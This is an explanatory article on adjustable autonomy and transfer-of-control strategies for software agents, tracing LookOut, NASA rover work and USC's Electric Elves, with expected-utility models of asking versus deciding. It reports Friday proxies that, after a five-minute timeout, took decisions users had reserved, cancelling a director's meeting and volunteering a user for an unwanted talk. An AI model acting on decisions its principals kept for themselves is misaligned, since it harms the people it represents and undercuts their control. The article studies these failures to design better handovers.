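# Adjustable autonomy and transfer-of-control strategies in software agent teams

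## What adjustable autonomy is, and the rules in use before 2000

Adjustable autonomy is the ability of a software agent to vary, case by case, how much it decides itself or leaves to others. In this field, an agent is a program, such as a scheduling assistant or the control software of a planetary rover, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without step-by-step commands. Research on the subject took shape in the 1990s. Most of it concerns when the program should hand a decision to a person and when it should keep the decision or take it back.

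A small office example shows most of the difficulty of adjustable autonomy. A researcher has a meeting with four colleagues at 3 pm. At 2:55 she is not in the building, and her software assistant has to tell the others whether she will be there. The assistant has her calendar and a location reading that puts her a few streets away, which fits equally well with her hurrying back and with her having forgotten. It has messaged her to ask, but she has not answered. It can announce that she is coming, announce that she is not, delay the meeting by 15 minutes, or keep waiting for her reply.

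An assistant of this sort, which represents one person in dealings with others, is a proxy agent. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) analysed this decision at length in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, first published in 2002, because it was the most common and the hardest that their own office proxies had to make. They treat the people and programs as a team and the meeting as a joint activity, a task that succeeds only if the members' separate parts fit together. Each member has a role, and the proxy's is to get its user to the room on time. If she is late or absent, the other four waste their time. Either she or the proxy can decide whether she is coming. Passing the right to decide from one to the other, in either direction, is a transfer of control.

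She knows her own movements better than the proxy does, so it could ask her every time. But interruptions take time and break concentration, and Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, warned that a proxy which confirmed every choice would swamp its user with requests about trivial matters. The usual way to weigh the harm of interrupting against the risk of a wrong guess is to compare expected utilities, which are calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proxy puts the chance that she is coming at 70 percent. Announcing that she will attend is worth 10 to the group if correct and −20 if four people then sit waiting for nobody, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If she answers a message at once, and a truthful "not coming" counts as 0, asking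 is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 minus the harm of interrupting her, which looks far better than guessing.

NASA researchers used the term adjustable autonomy more broadly. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) applied it to systems that can move between many levels of autonomy while running, whether a user, another system or the system itself changes the level. A level could refer to how complex a command the machine can carry out, how many of its subsystems it controls, how long it runs alone, or when it overrides manual control. A rover that can act on "find evidence of stratification in a rock" has more autonomy than one that can only drive ten metres straight ahead. These levels apply to the whole machine, much like the numbered scales engineers use to grade automation. The office work considers autonomy one decision at a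 time, so the same proxy may order lunch unprompted and still ask about the meeting.

### Uncertainty, harm and ability

By the end of the 1990s, several groups had proposed rules for when a program should transfer control to a person. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe later sorted these rules by the reason for the transfer.

One reason is uncertainty. At a 1999 workshop summarised in Hexmoor and Desiano (1999), *Autonomy control software*, James Gunderson and Worthy Martin divided it into uncertainty from the machine's sensors, from outside events and from the operator, and modelled each as a probability between 0 and 1. In their simulations, each of the three had its own direct effect on whether the agent could carry out its plan. They tied the autonomy an agent can support to whether it can reach its goals without outside resources. They took up the same question in a journal article, *The effects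 of uncertainty on plan success in a simulated maintenance robot domain* (Gunderson and Martin, 2000). Scerri and colleagues read the work as making uncertainty the only ground for a transfer, so that the agent must give up control when uncertainty is high. Such a rule does not account for the stakes. A program that is 70 percent sure of its user's wishes can reasonably order a sandwich, but should be more cautious about cancelling a meeting with the head of the division.

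Under the harm rule, an agent transfers control if its own mistake could do serious damage. Scerri and colleagues credit this rule to the Mars paper. That is a generous reading, because the harm discussed in that paper is mostly caused by people. Dorais and colleagues want a rover's software to stop a crew member from accidentally draining the batteries or overturning the vehicle, and they count the ability to override a harmful command as a higher level of autonomy. They argue for calling on people because it is simpler to build a control system that can ask a human for help than one that can handle every situation by itself.

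NASA's Johnson Space Center used adjustable autonomy in a 1997 test in which four people were sealed in a chamber for 91 days. Control software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew, a plant chamber and an incinerator. It ran round the clock for 73 days, with engineers intervening at times. An engineer could switch off the automatic control of one gas, rearrange the flow by hand and then switch the control back on. The software also requested laboratory results that its own sensors could not supply. Gas transfer took six to eight hours of shift work a week, plus some hours for each incineration and harvest. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation, but the two figures do not cover quite the same work, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

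The simplest rule is that the agent hands over what it cannot do. Scerri and colleagues trace this rule to Ferguson, Allen and Miller, who in 1996 described an assistant that planned train routes in conversation with its user. Its planner could handle only stretches of fewer than four hops between cities. When a user wanted a train to go from Atlanta to Syracuse, the program asked for a route, and the user supplied one through Charleston and Pittsburgh. The researchers had deliberately weakened the planner to make the user interact with it, so the example shows that a handover can work more than it shows what a real system could not do. The rule also doesn't cover decisions that both parties can make but one makes better, such as the one about the 3 pm meeting.

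### Horvitz's LookOut

The fourth rule, which received the fullest treatment, compares expected utilities. Horvitz worked it out in the 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a working prototype of an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar program. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step.

When the user opens an email, LookOut analyses the header, subject and text to estimate the probability that the user will want to check the calendar or schedule something. If it acts, it works out the date and time the sender implied, opens the calendar and fills in an appointment for the user to correct or save. The probability comes from a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. LookOut keeps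 collecting examples by recording whether the user turns to the calendar soon after reading a message. CAP, a 1994 meeting scheduler, had already learned scheduling habits from examples. LookOut is relevant to adjustable autonomy because of how it uses the probability.

Call the user's wish to schedule the goal, G, and call LookOut's action A. There are four possible outcomes, since LookOut acts or does not, and the user has the goal or does not. Horvitz gives each a utility between 0 and 1. With p as the probability that the user has the goal, given the text of the email, the two expected utilities are:

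EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

EU(do nothing) = p × u(nothing, goal) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, no goal)

Each is a straight line in p, and the two lines cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. LookOut should act when p is above p* and leave the user alone when p is below it. Let B be the gain from acting when the user wants it, u(act, goal) − u(nothing, goal), and let C be the loss from acting when she does not, u(nothing, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Setting the lines equal then gives p* = C / (B + C).

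Horvitz gives no example numbers, so the ones below are invented to fit the shape of his graphs. The last row is for another option, asking the user whether she wants help.

| LookOut's move | She wants an appointment | She does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Doing nothing when she wants the appointment scores 0.4, because she can still click the LookOut icon or make the entry by hand. Opening an unwanted calendar window scores 0.1. So B is 0.6, C is 0.9, and p* is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. If these are the only two options and p = 0.7 for a message, LookOut opens the calendar, because the expected utility is 0.73, compared with 0.58 for doing nothing.

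Asking the user first is less annoying than opening an unwanted window, but slightly less helpful than making a wanted appointment without asking. In the table, asking has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.1p, which is 0.87 at p = 0.7, higher than for either doing nothing or acting. Adding this option replaces the single threshold with two. Doing nothing and asking are equal where 1 − 0.6p = 0.8 + 0.1p, at p ≈ 0.29. Asking and acting are equal where 0.8 + 0.1p = 0.1 + 0.9p, at p = 0.875. LookOut therefore does nothing below 0.29, asks between 0.29 and 0.875, and acts above 0.875.

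The band in which asking is best depends on the user's circumstances, because the utilities do. If she is deep in other work, a needless question is worse than usual. Lowering its score from 0.8 to 0.6, with the other scores unchanged, narrows the band to between 0.44 and 0.83. Horvitz notes that failing to help a user who wants help is a worse outcome when she is rushed, which lowers the threshold for acting. The band disappears if asking scores 0.7 when she wants help and 0.5 when she doesn't. At p = 0.6, where acting and not acting both score 0.64, asking then scores only 0.62, and it is not the best choice at any other probability either.

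Horvitz added several features to limit the harm from wrong guesses. If LookOut cannot determine a day and time, it opens a view of the likely week and lets the user do the rest. It also waits before offering help, because data from several users indicated that people want more time with longer messages before they accept help, up to a point where the delay levels off. LookOut can fit this curve to an individual. Users can set the utilities themselves or set the two thresholds directly.

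That last option shows the method's weakness, which is the source of its utilities. LookOut ships with default utilities, and a threshold that a user picks by feel implies some set of utilities, but not which one. Horvitz reported no trial of whether the thresholds served people better than a cruder rule. In principle, though, the framework covers much of what the other rules were meant to handle. It accounts for uncertainty by having the agent ask when it is neither nearly certain that the user wants the service nor nearly certain that the user doesn't, and the limits of that range depend on the stakes. It accounts for harm through C. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, p* is 0.9, and at ninety-nine times it is 0.99. If the agent lacks ability, acting has a low utility even when the user wants the service, and when that utility falls below the utility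 of doing nothing, the agent has no reason to act at any probability.

### A person who answers, and nobody else waiting

Horvitz's scheme gives asking a single score for each state of the user's wishes, regardless of how long she takes to reply or whether she replies at all. Scerri and colleagues noted that early work commonly assumed that whoever gets the question will answer it promptly. They criticised LookOut for leaving out the case where no timely answer comes. This is slightly unfair, because LookOut does handle silence. It waits for a time that depends on p, shows a small apologetic gesture and disappears, in effect treating silence as "no". That is sensible for LookOut, since the email is still there and the user can click the icon whenever she likes.

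The NASA group planned for people who could not reply in time. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to make the round trip between Earth and Mars. In a simulated arrival at Saturn that Dorais and colleagues describe, the spacecraft's main engine overheats and the software starts the backup engine itself, because Earth is too far away to wait for a command. The engineers knew about the delay years ahead, so they could decide beforehand that the craft would act alone. But the researcher on her way to the 3 pm meeting usually answers her messages, and her proxy cannot tell in advance that she won't answer today.

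The other assumption is that a pending question delays only the person who has to answer it. LookOut has one user, and a late or missing appointment affects only her. The train-routing assistant likewise waited on a user who was sitting in front of it, and no one else depended on the reply. If LookOut's rule were applied to the 3 pm meeting, it would ask at 70 percent, which is the right choice by its own calculation. It would then time out and withdraw, leaving four people in a room with no word on whether to start. The same group at the University of Southern California had put proxy agents in charge of its own meetings in 2000, and the resulting errors led it to look for a different kind of rule.

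## Electric Elves and the errors of its first design, 2000

Electric Elves was a team of software agents that handled routine office tasks for Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The group studied teams of agents and tested the system in its own daily work. The agents rescheduled meetings, found speakers, ordered lunch and kept track of where people were. They ran round the clock from 1 June 2000, according to the institute's project home page, *Electric Elves*. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the work to find out whether such agents could one day keep track of soldiers and sailors in manoeuvres involving thousands of troops.

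### One Friday for each person

Each member of the group had a proxy called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reach its user through a dialogue box on a workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm VII wireless handheld computer. *Electric Elves*, a 2002 article by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, lists the sources Friday combined to work out where the user was: the user's calendar, a GPS receiver attached to the Palm for use outdoors, infrared signals inside the building, and activity on the user's computer. These sources gave Friday a fair idea of where someone was but a much poorer idea of whether she meant to come to a meeting. If she seemed too far away to arrive in time, Friday sent a message asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without her. It passed her answer to the other Fridays, which told their own users.

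The proxies coordinated through STEAM, a general model of teamwork that Tambe had published in 1997. Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues explain its three sets of rules in *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members* (2000). One set makes team members tell each other when a joint task starts or ends, so that nobody carries on with a task the others have dropped. Another has the team look for a substitute when a member fails in a critical role. Under the third, members send only messages whose benefit outweighs their cost. STEAM treated a meeting as a joint task that required everyone to arrive at the same time, so when a user was late, her Friday had to report something to the rest. The rules did not specify whether Friday or its user should decide what to report.

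STEAM also required every role in the team to have an owner. The weekly research meeting needed a presenter, and the agents filled that role by auction. Each Friday could bid for its user, stating whether the user was capable of giving the talk and whether they were willing. In one auction, Jay Modi's Friday bid that he was capable but unwilling, and Paul Scerri's Friday won with the highest bid. Users could watch an auction on screen and intervene.

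Scerri and colleagues list four decisions that either a person or the software could make. Friday had to judge whether its user would be on time for a meeting, whether its user was willing to take an open role, and whether to order lunch and what to order. The auction agent had to decide when to close bidding and assign the role. It could wait days for bids, but the team leader might want a say even if every bid was accurate, for instance to stop the same person from presenting every week. The agents handled lunch more simply than the other decisions.

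Published figures for the size of the system differ, mostly because they count different things. Scerri and colleagues count ten users between June and December 2000, with five to ten Fridays usually running at once. Chalupsky and colleagues put the system at about 15 agents, of which nine were proxies for nine people. The others included a flight tracker, a scheduler and two matchmakers, which looked up who had the skills or interests for a task. A USC Viterbi news release, *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001), also describes a nine-person group. A 2008 retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, also titled *Electric Elves*, refers to "almost a dozen" personal assistants over seven months. Short-term visitors sometimes had a temporary Friday, so a total for the whole period can be larger than the number on any given day. By any of these counts, most users belonged to the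 group that had built the system.

### Two decision trees

The group copied its first design from CAP, the 1994 meeting scheduler that learned a user's habits from examples. Like CAP, Friday used C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. C4.5 builds the tree from past cases whose decisions are known. It finds the question that best separates cases with different decisions, splits the cases by their answers, and repeats the process on each smaller group. Each path through the finished tree can be read as an if-then rule.

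When Friday detected that its user would probably miss the start of a meeting, it proposed a remedy, such as a five-minute delay, in a dialogue box that gave the reason and listed the alternatives. A check box let her say whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. Her response therefore provided two examples, one of what she wanted done and one of whether she wanted to be asked. Friday stored them with about a dozen attributes of the situation, including the user's seniority, office location and current whereabouts, and the meeting's time, place, number of attendees and the rank of the most senior attendee.

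C4.5 then built two decision trees. The first used eleven attributes to predict which remedy the user would choose. The second used twelve, including the first tree's prediction, to predict whether she would let Friday act without asking. A user could therefore let Friday delay meetings without asking but require it to ask before cancelling one. If the second tree predicted that the user would let Friday act, Friday carried out the remedy predicted by the first; otherwise it asked her and waited.

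LookOut, Horvitz's calendar assistant, also learned from examples, but it used the resulting probability in a comparison of utilities. Friday had no utilities, so it relied on its user's answers about when to ask, on the reasonable assumption that people want to be consulted when the stakes are high. The practical advantage was that nobody in the group had to put a number on the harm of a cancelled meeting.

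In early tests, Tambe and colleagues took 58 real meetings from users' scheduling programs and split them at random, five times over, into 36 for training and 22 for testing. Friday's accuracy in predicting users' answers about its autonomy usually rose to as much as 91 percent, or 20 cases out of 22. Training on more than 36 examples did not improve it. Meetings of middling importance caused particular trouble. Users' answers about them sometimes looked inconsistent, either because they were or because they depended on factors the attributes didn't include.

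In March 2000, Scerri and colleagues described a two-week live trial with five people, two Palms and a GPS receiver. They reported on two of the more experienced users. The first supplied 20 cases, and after ten meetings that user's proxy made no more errors in choosing a remedy. The second supplied ten cases, and the errors continued, apparently because this person would delay one meeting, cancel the next and skip another. The first user eventually gave the proxy full autonomy, and the second gave it none.

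That division is sensible, and it suggests that the check box worked as intended. But both tests treated all mistakes alike, so a wrong cancellation counted the same as a delay of the wrong length. They also measured how well Friday predicted a user's answer, which left open what it should do if the user didn't answer.

### No answer, and a five-minute limit

The second user had kept every decision, and so had to be reachable whenever one came up. Users who withheld decisions from Friday were sometimes unavailable when it asked. Friday then kept waiting, because "ask" came with no instruction for what to do if the user didn't reply. The other team members walked to the meeting room, waited for word from the absent user's Friday, and left having wasted their time.

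The group responded by adding a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday took the action that the first tree recommended, and performance improved. Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues wrote *Electric Elves*, a paper for a November 2000 symposium, while the decision trees were still in use. They reported that proxies had correctly delayed meetings for users who were held up on the drive to the institute and could not reply.

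The limit also changed the effect of the second tree's "ask" verdict, which had left the decision to the user. Now the decision passed to the first tree if the user did not answer within five minutes. This affected exactly the decisions that users had chosen not to entrust to Friday.

How often Friday made such a decision depended on how fast people replied. The group later estimated the average reply time at five minutes for a user at a workstation, an hour for a user on a Palm, and two days for a user deciding whether to give a presentation. If a reply is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the chance of getting one within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average reply time. Then 63 percent of replies from a workstation would arrive within a five-minute limit, compared with 8 percent from a Palm and fewer than one in 500 about presentations. Friday would therefore have made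 the decision more than nine times in ten when the user was on the road, which is when attendance was most in doubt.

### Four errors

With the time limit in place, the group ran the system continuously, and it made some serious mistakes. Scerri and colleagues later described four of them.

In the first error, Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. Scerri and colleagues attributed this to over-generalisation, meaning that Friday had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples. As an invented example, suppose Tambe had been away from the building before three meetings, each with a single colleague, and had cancelled all three. C4.5 could separate these cases from the others by the number of people attending and the user's location. The resulting rule would cancel any two-person meeting when he was away, including one with the director. Friday did record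 the rank of the most senior person attending, but C4.5 uses an attribute only if it helps to sort the existing cases. If none of the three colleagues was senior, rank would have made no difference to the sorting.

Pynadath and colleagues had noticed one or two wrong cancellations by the time they wrote their symposium paper, and they suggested another cause. C4.5 does not take into account how serious an error is. Suppose ten past cases end up on the same branch of the tree, and the user cancelled the meeting in seven of them and delayed it in three. The tree outputs "cancel" because that is the most common answer. If a wrong cancellation lowers the group's utility by 50 and an unnecessary delay lowers it by 5, cancelling has an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15, and delaying has an expected loss of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. A program that compared expected utilities would delay the meeting, even though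 the user probably wanted to cancel it.

The second error affected the whole group. David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the weekly research meeting after the five-minute time limit expired and forced it to choose. If the trees had been working alone, Friday would have kept waiting for him. Instead, it had to make a decision that it was badly placed to make. A short delay would have taken a little of the others' time and left Pynadath able to reply. The dialogue box included delays among its options, but the first tree chose whichever option best matched the user's past behaviour. It could not favour an action because it was reversible or gave the user more time to reply.

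In the third mistake, a Friday delayed one meeting by five minutes almost 50 times, for a total of about four hours. Scerri and colleagues say that it was applying a learned rule correctly. Its user was presumably not in the room when the meeting was due, and in that situation the user usually asked for another five minutes. Five minutes later the situation was the same, so the rule produced another delay. Each change went out to the other attendees, but the training examples contained nothing about how these changes affected them.

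Adding the other people's costs to the calculation would not have been enough to prevent this, because Friday's trees evaluated only one moment at a time. Suppose each five-minute delay costs the group 1 and starting without the missing person costs 6. A program that compares only these two numbers will delay the meeting every time, and after fifty delays the total cost is 50. A single half-hour delay might have cost 3, and starting without the missing person would have cost 6. To find either of these better options, the program has to add up the cost of the whole sequence before it takes the first step.

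In the fourth error, Tambe's Friday again generalised from a few examples and volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. According to Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday tried to ask Tambe first, so the second tree had correctly treated the decision as his. When he had not replied after five minutes, Friday followed the faulty rule in the first tree and volunteered him.

Friday probably did not need to gain more time for Tambe, although Scerri and colleagues group this case with the cancelled research meeting as one in which it should have done so. Bids for a presentation could arrive over several days, and the agents later closed auctions without a bid from everyone, so a day or two of silence from Tambe would have done the team very little harm. The five-minute limit made sense for meetings that were about to start, when people were already gathering in a room, but Friday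 applied it to a question that people took two days on average to answer.

Scerri and colleagues do not say how many decisions Friday made in the same period, so the four cases show how the design could fail but not how often it did. All the errors come from a single office, and the people who reported them had built both this design and its replacement. Still, cancelling the division director's meeting is the kind of mistake that makes people switch an assistant off, even if it usually makes good decisions.

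Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 might in theory have learned to balance all these costs with enough training data, but Friday was unlikely to get that much. One of the more experienced users in the two-week trial had produced 20 cases, and few of any user's meetings are with the division director. The group was already using a more promising method elsewhere, in which proxies weighed the expected wait for an answer against its value. The office proxies made no such calculation when a person was slow to reply. In a simulated helicopter evacuation described by Tambe and colleagues, the proxies could query a database for the positions of enemy missiles, or skip the query and have the helicopters fly higher, which was safe but slower. They skipped the query when the database took more than 15 seconds to respond.

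The group blamed the failures on rules that transfer control once and then stick to the result, and it thought most earlier work on adjustable autonomy relied on such rules. But it had tried only one of them, and the others would not all have failed in the same way. Horvitz's comparison of expected utilities would probably have stopped Friday from cancelling the director's meeting without asking, but it would not have settled what Friday should do if Tambe never answered. When the group later modelled the problem mathematically, waiting indefinitely scored far worse than any alternative, and the five-minute limit scored well only where Friday's judgement was about as good as its user's.

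## The expected value of a transfer-of-control strategy

Scerri and colleagues replaced Friday's fixed rules for deciding or asking with the transfer-of-control strategy, a conditional sequence of moves that an agent plans and then follows until someone makes the decision. Some moves pass the decision to a person or back to the agent. Others change the team's arrangements to allow more time for the decision, for instance by postponing a meeting. Their 2002 article shows how to calculate the expected utility of any such sequence, so that an agent can compare a plan to ask and wait ten minutes with a plan to postpone first and then ask.

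### The problem and the notation

The article defines an adjustable autonomy problem by six items, ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩. A is the agent, α the joint activity, ρ the agent's role in it, and ≍ the coordination constraints that tie this role to the roles of the others. The decision is d, and E is the set of people and programs able to make it. For the researcher who is missing at 2:55 pm, A is her proxy, α is the 3 pm meeting, and ρ is getting her there on time. The constraint ≍ is that all five people arrive together, d is whether she will attend, and E contains her and the proxy. Members of E need not belong to the team, so E could also include a secretary who keeps her diary but is not going to the meeting.

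The agent can pass d to anyone in E, as often and for as long as it likes. It can't be sure when an answer will come or how good it will be, and if it asks by email it may not even know whether the person has read the question. It can also take what the article calls a D action, which changes ≍. For a meeting, that means postponing it by some number of minutes or cancelling it. Other teams might reorder their tasks or swap roles. Every D action has a drawback, which is sometimes too large for the action to be useful. The agent that auctioned research presentations could in principle have moved the weekly research meeting to gain time, but the group judged the drawback far too large.

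Strategies are written as sequences of letters. A means that the agent decides, e means that another party, usually the user, has control, and D means that the agent postpones the activity. A number in brackets is a time limit, so e(5)A means "ask, wait five minutes, then decide". In eDeA, the agent asks, postpones the activity if no answer comes, waits a while longer for an answer and finally decides for itself. In ADAe, the agent tries to decide, postpones the activity if its processor is too busy, tries again, and hands over to the user if it still has no decision. When no time limits are shown, the agent makes each move at the best possible moment.

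When Friday had learned to ask, its original behaviour was the strategy e. The five-minute limit changed this to e(5)A. Horvitz's LookOut chooses between A and e, if doing nothing counts as a decision by the agent. Many more strategies are available, since two possible deciders and one kind of postponement allow up to 54 sequences of four moves that begin with a transfer, without counting different timings.

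### Four quantities

One of the calculation's four inputs is the expected quality of each party's decision, which is its expected utility before subtracting anything for delay. For the proxy that estimated a 70 percent chance that its user was coming, announcing that she would attend had a quality of 1. Quality may change with time, since a user can judge better at 2:55 than at noon whether she will make a 3 pm meeting.

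Another input is the probability that a party will reply at each moment after being asked. The article represents this as a probability density, P(t), so the area under the curve up to a given time is the chance of a reply by then.

The third is the wait cost, W(t), which is what the team has lost if the decision is still unmade at time t. Scerri and colleagues assume that W never falls and that it stops rising at some deadline, when delay can do no further damage. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, first presented in 1997, had already distinguished several forms of such a cost in decisions about which injured people to take to hospital first. They separated urgency, where every further minute does some harm, from a deadline, where waiting does almost no harm up to a certain point and a great deal after it. In a third case there is a deadline, but nobody knows exactly when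 it falls. Their measure, the expected cost of delayed action, is the difference between the value of the best action now and the value of the best action later. The article on Electric Elves adds a choice between two deciders, one of whom may not answer, which this measure does not cover.

The last input gives the time the D action gains and the loss to the team from taking it. A 15-minute postponement, for example, reduces the team's loss from waiting to what it would have been 15 minutes earlier.

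### One segment at a time

Let a be the quality of the agent's decision and b the quality of the user's, both constant. If the agent decides at once, the strategy is worth

EU(A) = a − W(0).

If the user has control without a limit, the utility depends on when she replies. A reply at time t is worth b − W(t). Multiplying this by the probability of a reply at t, and adding up over all possible times, gives

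EU(e) = ∫₀^∞ P(t) [b − W(t)] dt.

A timeout at T splits the calculation into two segments. Up to T the sum is the same as before. The remaining probability, S(T), is the chance that no reply has come by T, and in that case the agent decides and the team has already paid W(T):

EU(eA) = ∫₀^T P(t) [b − W(t)] dt + S(T) [a − W(T)].

With a postponement, there is one more segment. Suppose the agent postpones at time Δ, gaining v minutes at a price of k. By then the team has lost W(Δ). From that point the wait cost behaves as if the clock had gone back by v minutes, so between Δ and a later time t it grows by W(t − v) − W(Δ − v). The utility of a decision by the user at t is therefore

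b − W(Δ) + W(Δ − v) − W(t − v) − k.

The two middle terms have their signs reversed in the article's running text, which would make the team better off the longer it waited after a postponement. The article's table of equations has the signs given here. The expected value of the whole strategy eDeA is the sum of three parts: replies before Δ, worth b − W(t); replies between Δ and T, worth the expression above; and silence until T, worth the same expression with a in place of b and T in place of t. Longer strategies are calculated the same way, with more segments.

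### A timeout with numbers

In an appendix, Scerri and colleagues choose specific functions for these equations. The reply density is r × e^(−rt), where r is a constant reply rate and 1/r is the average reply time. The wait cost is w × e^(wt), so a long delay is much worse than a short one. They note that a polynomial would also have worked, but the exponential makes the mathematics simpler. Oddly, w sets both the starting cost and how fast it grows.

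There is a short way to find the best timeout. Suppose the proxy has heard nothing by time T and considers waiting a tiny interval longer. The chance of a reply in that interval is r times its length, and a reply would improve the decision by b − a. Meanwhile the wait cost grows, whether she replies or not, at the rate w² × e^(wT). The proxy should go on waiting as long as r(b − a) is larger than this growth. They are equal when

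T = (1/w) × ln( r(b − a) / w² ).

Differentiating EU(eA) with respect to T gives the same answer. If r(b − a) is smaller than w², the formula gives a negative time, so the agent should decide at once.

This example uses the invented values a = 15, b = 50 and w = 0.3 per minute for the 3 pm meeting. The wait cost is then 0.3 when the proxy asks, 1.3 after five minutes, 6 after ten and 27 after fifteen, doubling roughly every 2.3 minutes. The average reply times are the group's estimates of five minutes at a workstation and an hour on a Palm.

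At the workstation, r is 0.2, so each further minute of waiting is worth 0.2 × 35 = 7. The wait cost grows by 0.4 a minute at five minutes, 1.8 a minute at ten, and 7 a minute at 14.5. With the Palm, each further minute is worth only 35 / 60 = 0.58, and the wait cost grows faster than that after 6.2 minutes.

| Strategy | Average reply in 5 minutes | Average reply in 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
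| A: decide at once | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| e(5)A: ask, decide after 5 minutes | 36.2 | 16.5 |
| eA with the best timeout | 44.8 (14.5 minutes) | 16.6 (6.2 minutes) |
| e: wait without limit, costs capped at 60 minutes | about −312 | about −7.7 million |

The proxy should wait less time for the person who takes longer to reply, because waiting helps only if an answer is likely to arrive before the delay does much harm. With the Palm, the proxy decides for itself nine times in ten even with the best timeout, so asking gains less than two points over not asking.

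The five-minute limit does reasonably well in the office when the proxy's judgement is nearly as good as the user's. With a = 45, it scores 47.3 and the best timeout scores 47.6. With a = 5, a tenth of the user's quality, it scores 32.6 and the best timeout scores 44.3. Under the limit, the proxy takes control while the user is still quite likely to reply, which matters most when the proxy's judgement is much worse than hers.

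The limit was much later for presentations, which had an average reply time of two days. If the decision qualities stay the same and the wait cost follows the same formula with w = 1 per day, the best timeout is about 2.9 days, with an expected utility of 34.3. Deciding after five minutes gives an expected utility of 14.1, almost exactly what Friday would get without asking.

The large negative numbers in the last row should be read with some caution. If replies take five minutes on average, the chance of no reply within an hour is about six in a million. The formula gives a wait cost of almost 20 million at that point, so this unlikely event alone lowers the expected utility by 121 points. The result depends heavily on when costs stop rising. With a cap at 30 minutes, waiting without limit would score 32.5, and with a cap at 90 minutes, about −7,200. In a real meeting, the other four people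 would go back to their desks long before the loss reached 400,000 times the value of a good decision. The calculation does show that open-ended waiting is dangerous when costs accelerate, but the size of the loss comes mostly from the exponential curve.

### When the agent should take control back

Lemma 1 in the article gives the general condition for ending a strategy with A. An agent that has passed control to someone else should plan to take it back if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the two deciders. With the numbers above, that difference is 35, so an agent that expects to lose more than 35 by waiting does better to make the decision itself, even though its decision is worse.

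The best strategy therefore depends on how the wait cost grows. Suppose that it rises steadily, by 1 a minute, and that the user replies after five minutes on average. When the proxy asks, it can expect to lose 5 by waiting for her. If she has not replied after ten minutes, it can still expect to lose 5 from then on, because with a constant reply rate the expected remaining wait is always five minutes. The costs already incurred are the same whatever the proxy does next. So if waiting was right at the start, it stays right however long she takes, and the best strategy is e, with no timeout. Its expected value is 50 − 5 = 45, compared with 15 for deciding at once.

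With an average reply time of an hour, the same steady cost gives an expected loss of 60. This is more than the 35 that the user's better judgement is worth, so the proxy should not ask. If the cost is 0.5 a minute, the expected loss is 30, and waiting without limit is again the best choice, with an expected value of 20 against 15 for not asking. Under steady costs and a constant reply rate, a timeout therefore never improves on the better of the two simple strategies, not asking and waiting without limit. Scerri and colleagues also draw this conclusion, although their application led them to the opposite one.

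Recent work on software agents combines the same assumptions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that send questions to one person, who has a fixed probability of being available in each period. Each period a task remains unfinished carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 and the person is available half the time, an agent with a question pending can expect to wait two periods and lose 2, however long it has already waited. It may search its records in the meantime, and it stops searching when repeated failures make another search no longer worthwhile. It never stops waiting for the person, because it cannot finish the task by guessing the missing information. The strategy A, in the 2002 notation, is therefore unavailable.

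Real people may not reply at a constant rate. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) reports a median reply time of 47 minutes between pairs of email users, and a mean of 1,157 minutes, or more than 19 hours. If the reply rate were constant, a mean that long would imply a median of about 800 minutes. Most people answer quickly and a few take days, so a long silence is evidence that the answer will not come soon. Answers to a dialogue box may follow a different pattern, but a mixture of quick and slow repliers is likely wherever the agent does not know what the person is doing.

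Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the user is at her desk and replies in five minutes on average, and a 20 percent chance that she is out and takes an hour on average. The wait cost rises steadily by 1 a minute, and the quality difference is still 35. If she were certain to be at her desk, the proxy should wait without limit, and if she were certain to be out, it should decide at once. With this uncertainty, it should ask, wait about 22 minutes, and then decide. If she hasn't replied by then, the chance that she is out has risen from 20 to 93 percent. A timeout can therefore be right even when the wait cost doesn't accelerate, as long as the user's silence helps indicate whether she is available.

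A deadline can favour either deciding before it or waiting past it. Suppose the wait cost is negligible for 15 minutes, after which the other four leave and the team loses 40. The proxy should keep the question open until just before 3:15 and then decide, because 40 is more than the 35 it gives up by using its own judgement. If the team would lose only 30, the proxy should let the deadline pass and keep waiting for her answer. Waiting without limit can also be best when an exponential wait cost has a low cap. If the wait cost in the office example stops rising at 15 minutes, when it has reached 27, waiting without limit has an expected value of 46.6, which is higher than that of the 14.5-minute timeout.

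### When a postponement pays

By Lemma 2, adding a D action to a strategy is worthwhile if the wait costs it is expected to save exceed the cost of the action. Some consequences of this condition are less obvious, because the saving depends on the reply that the agent is waiting for.

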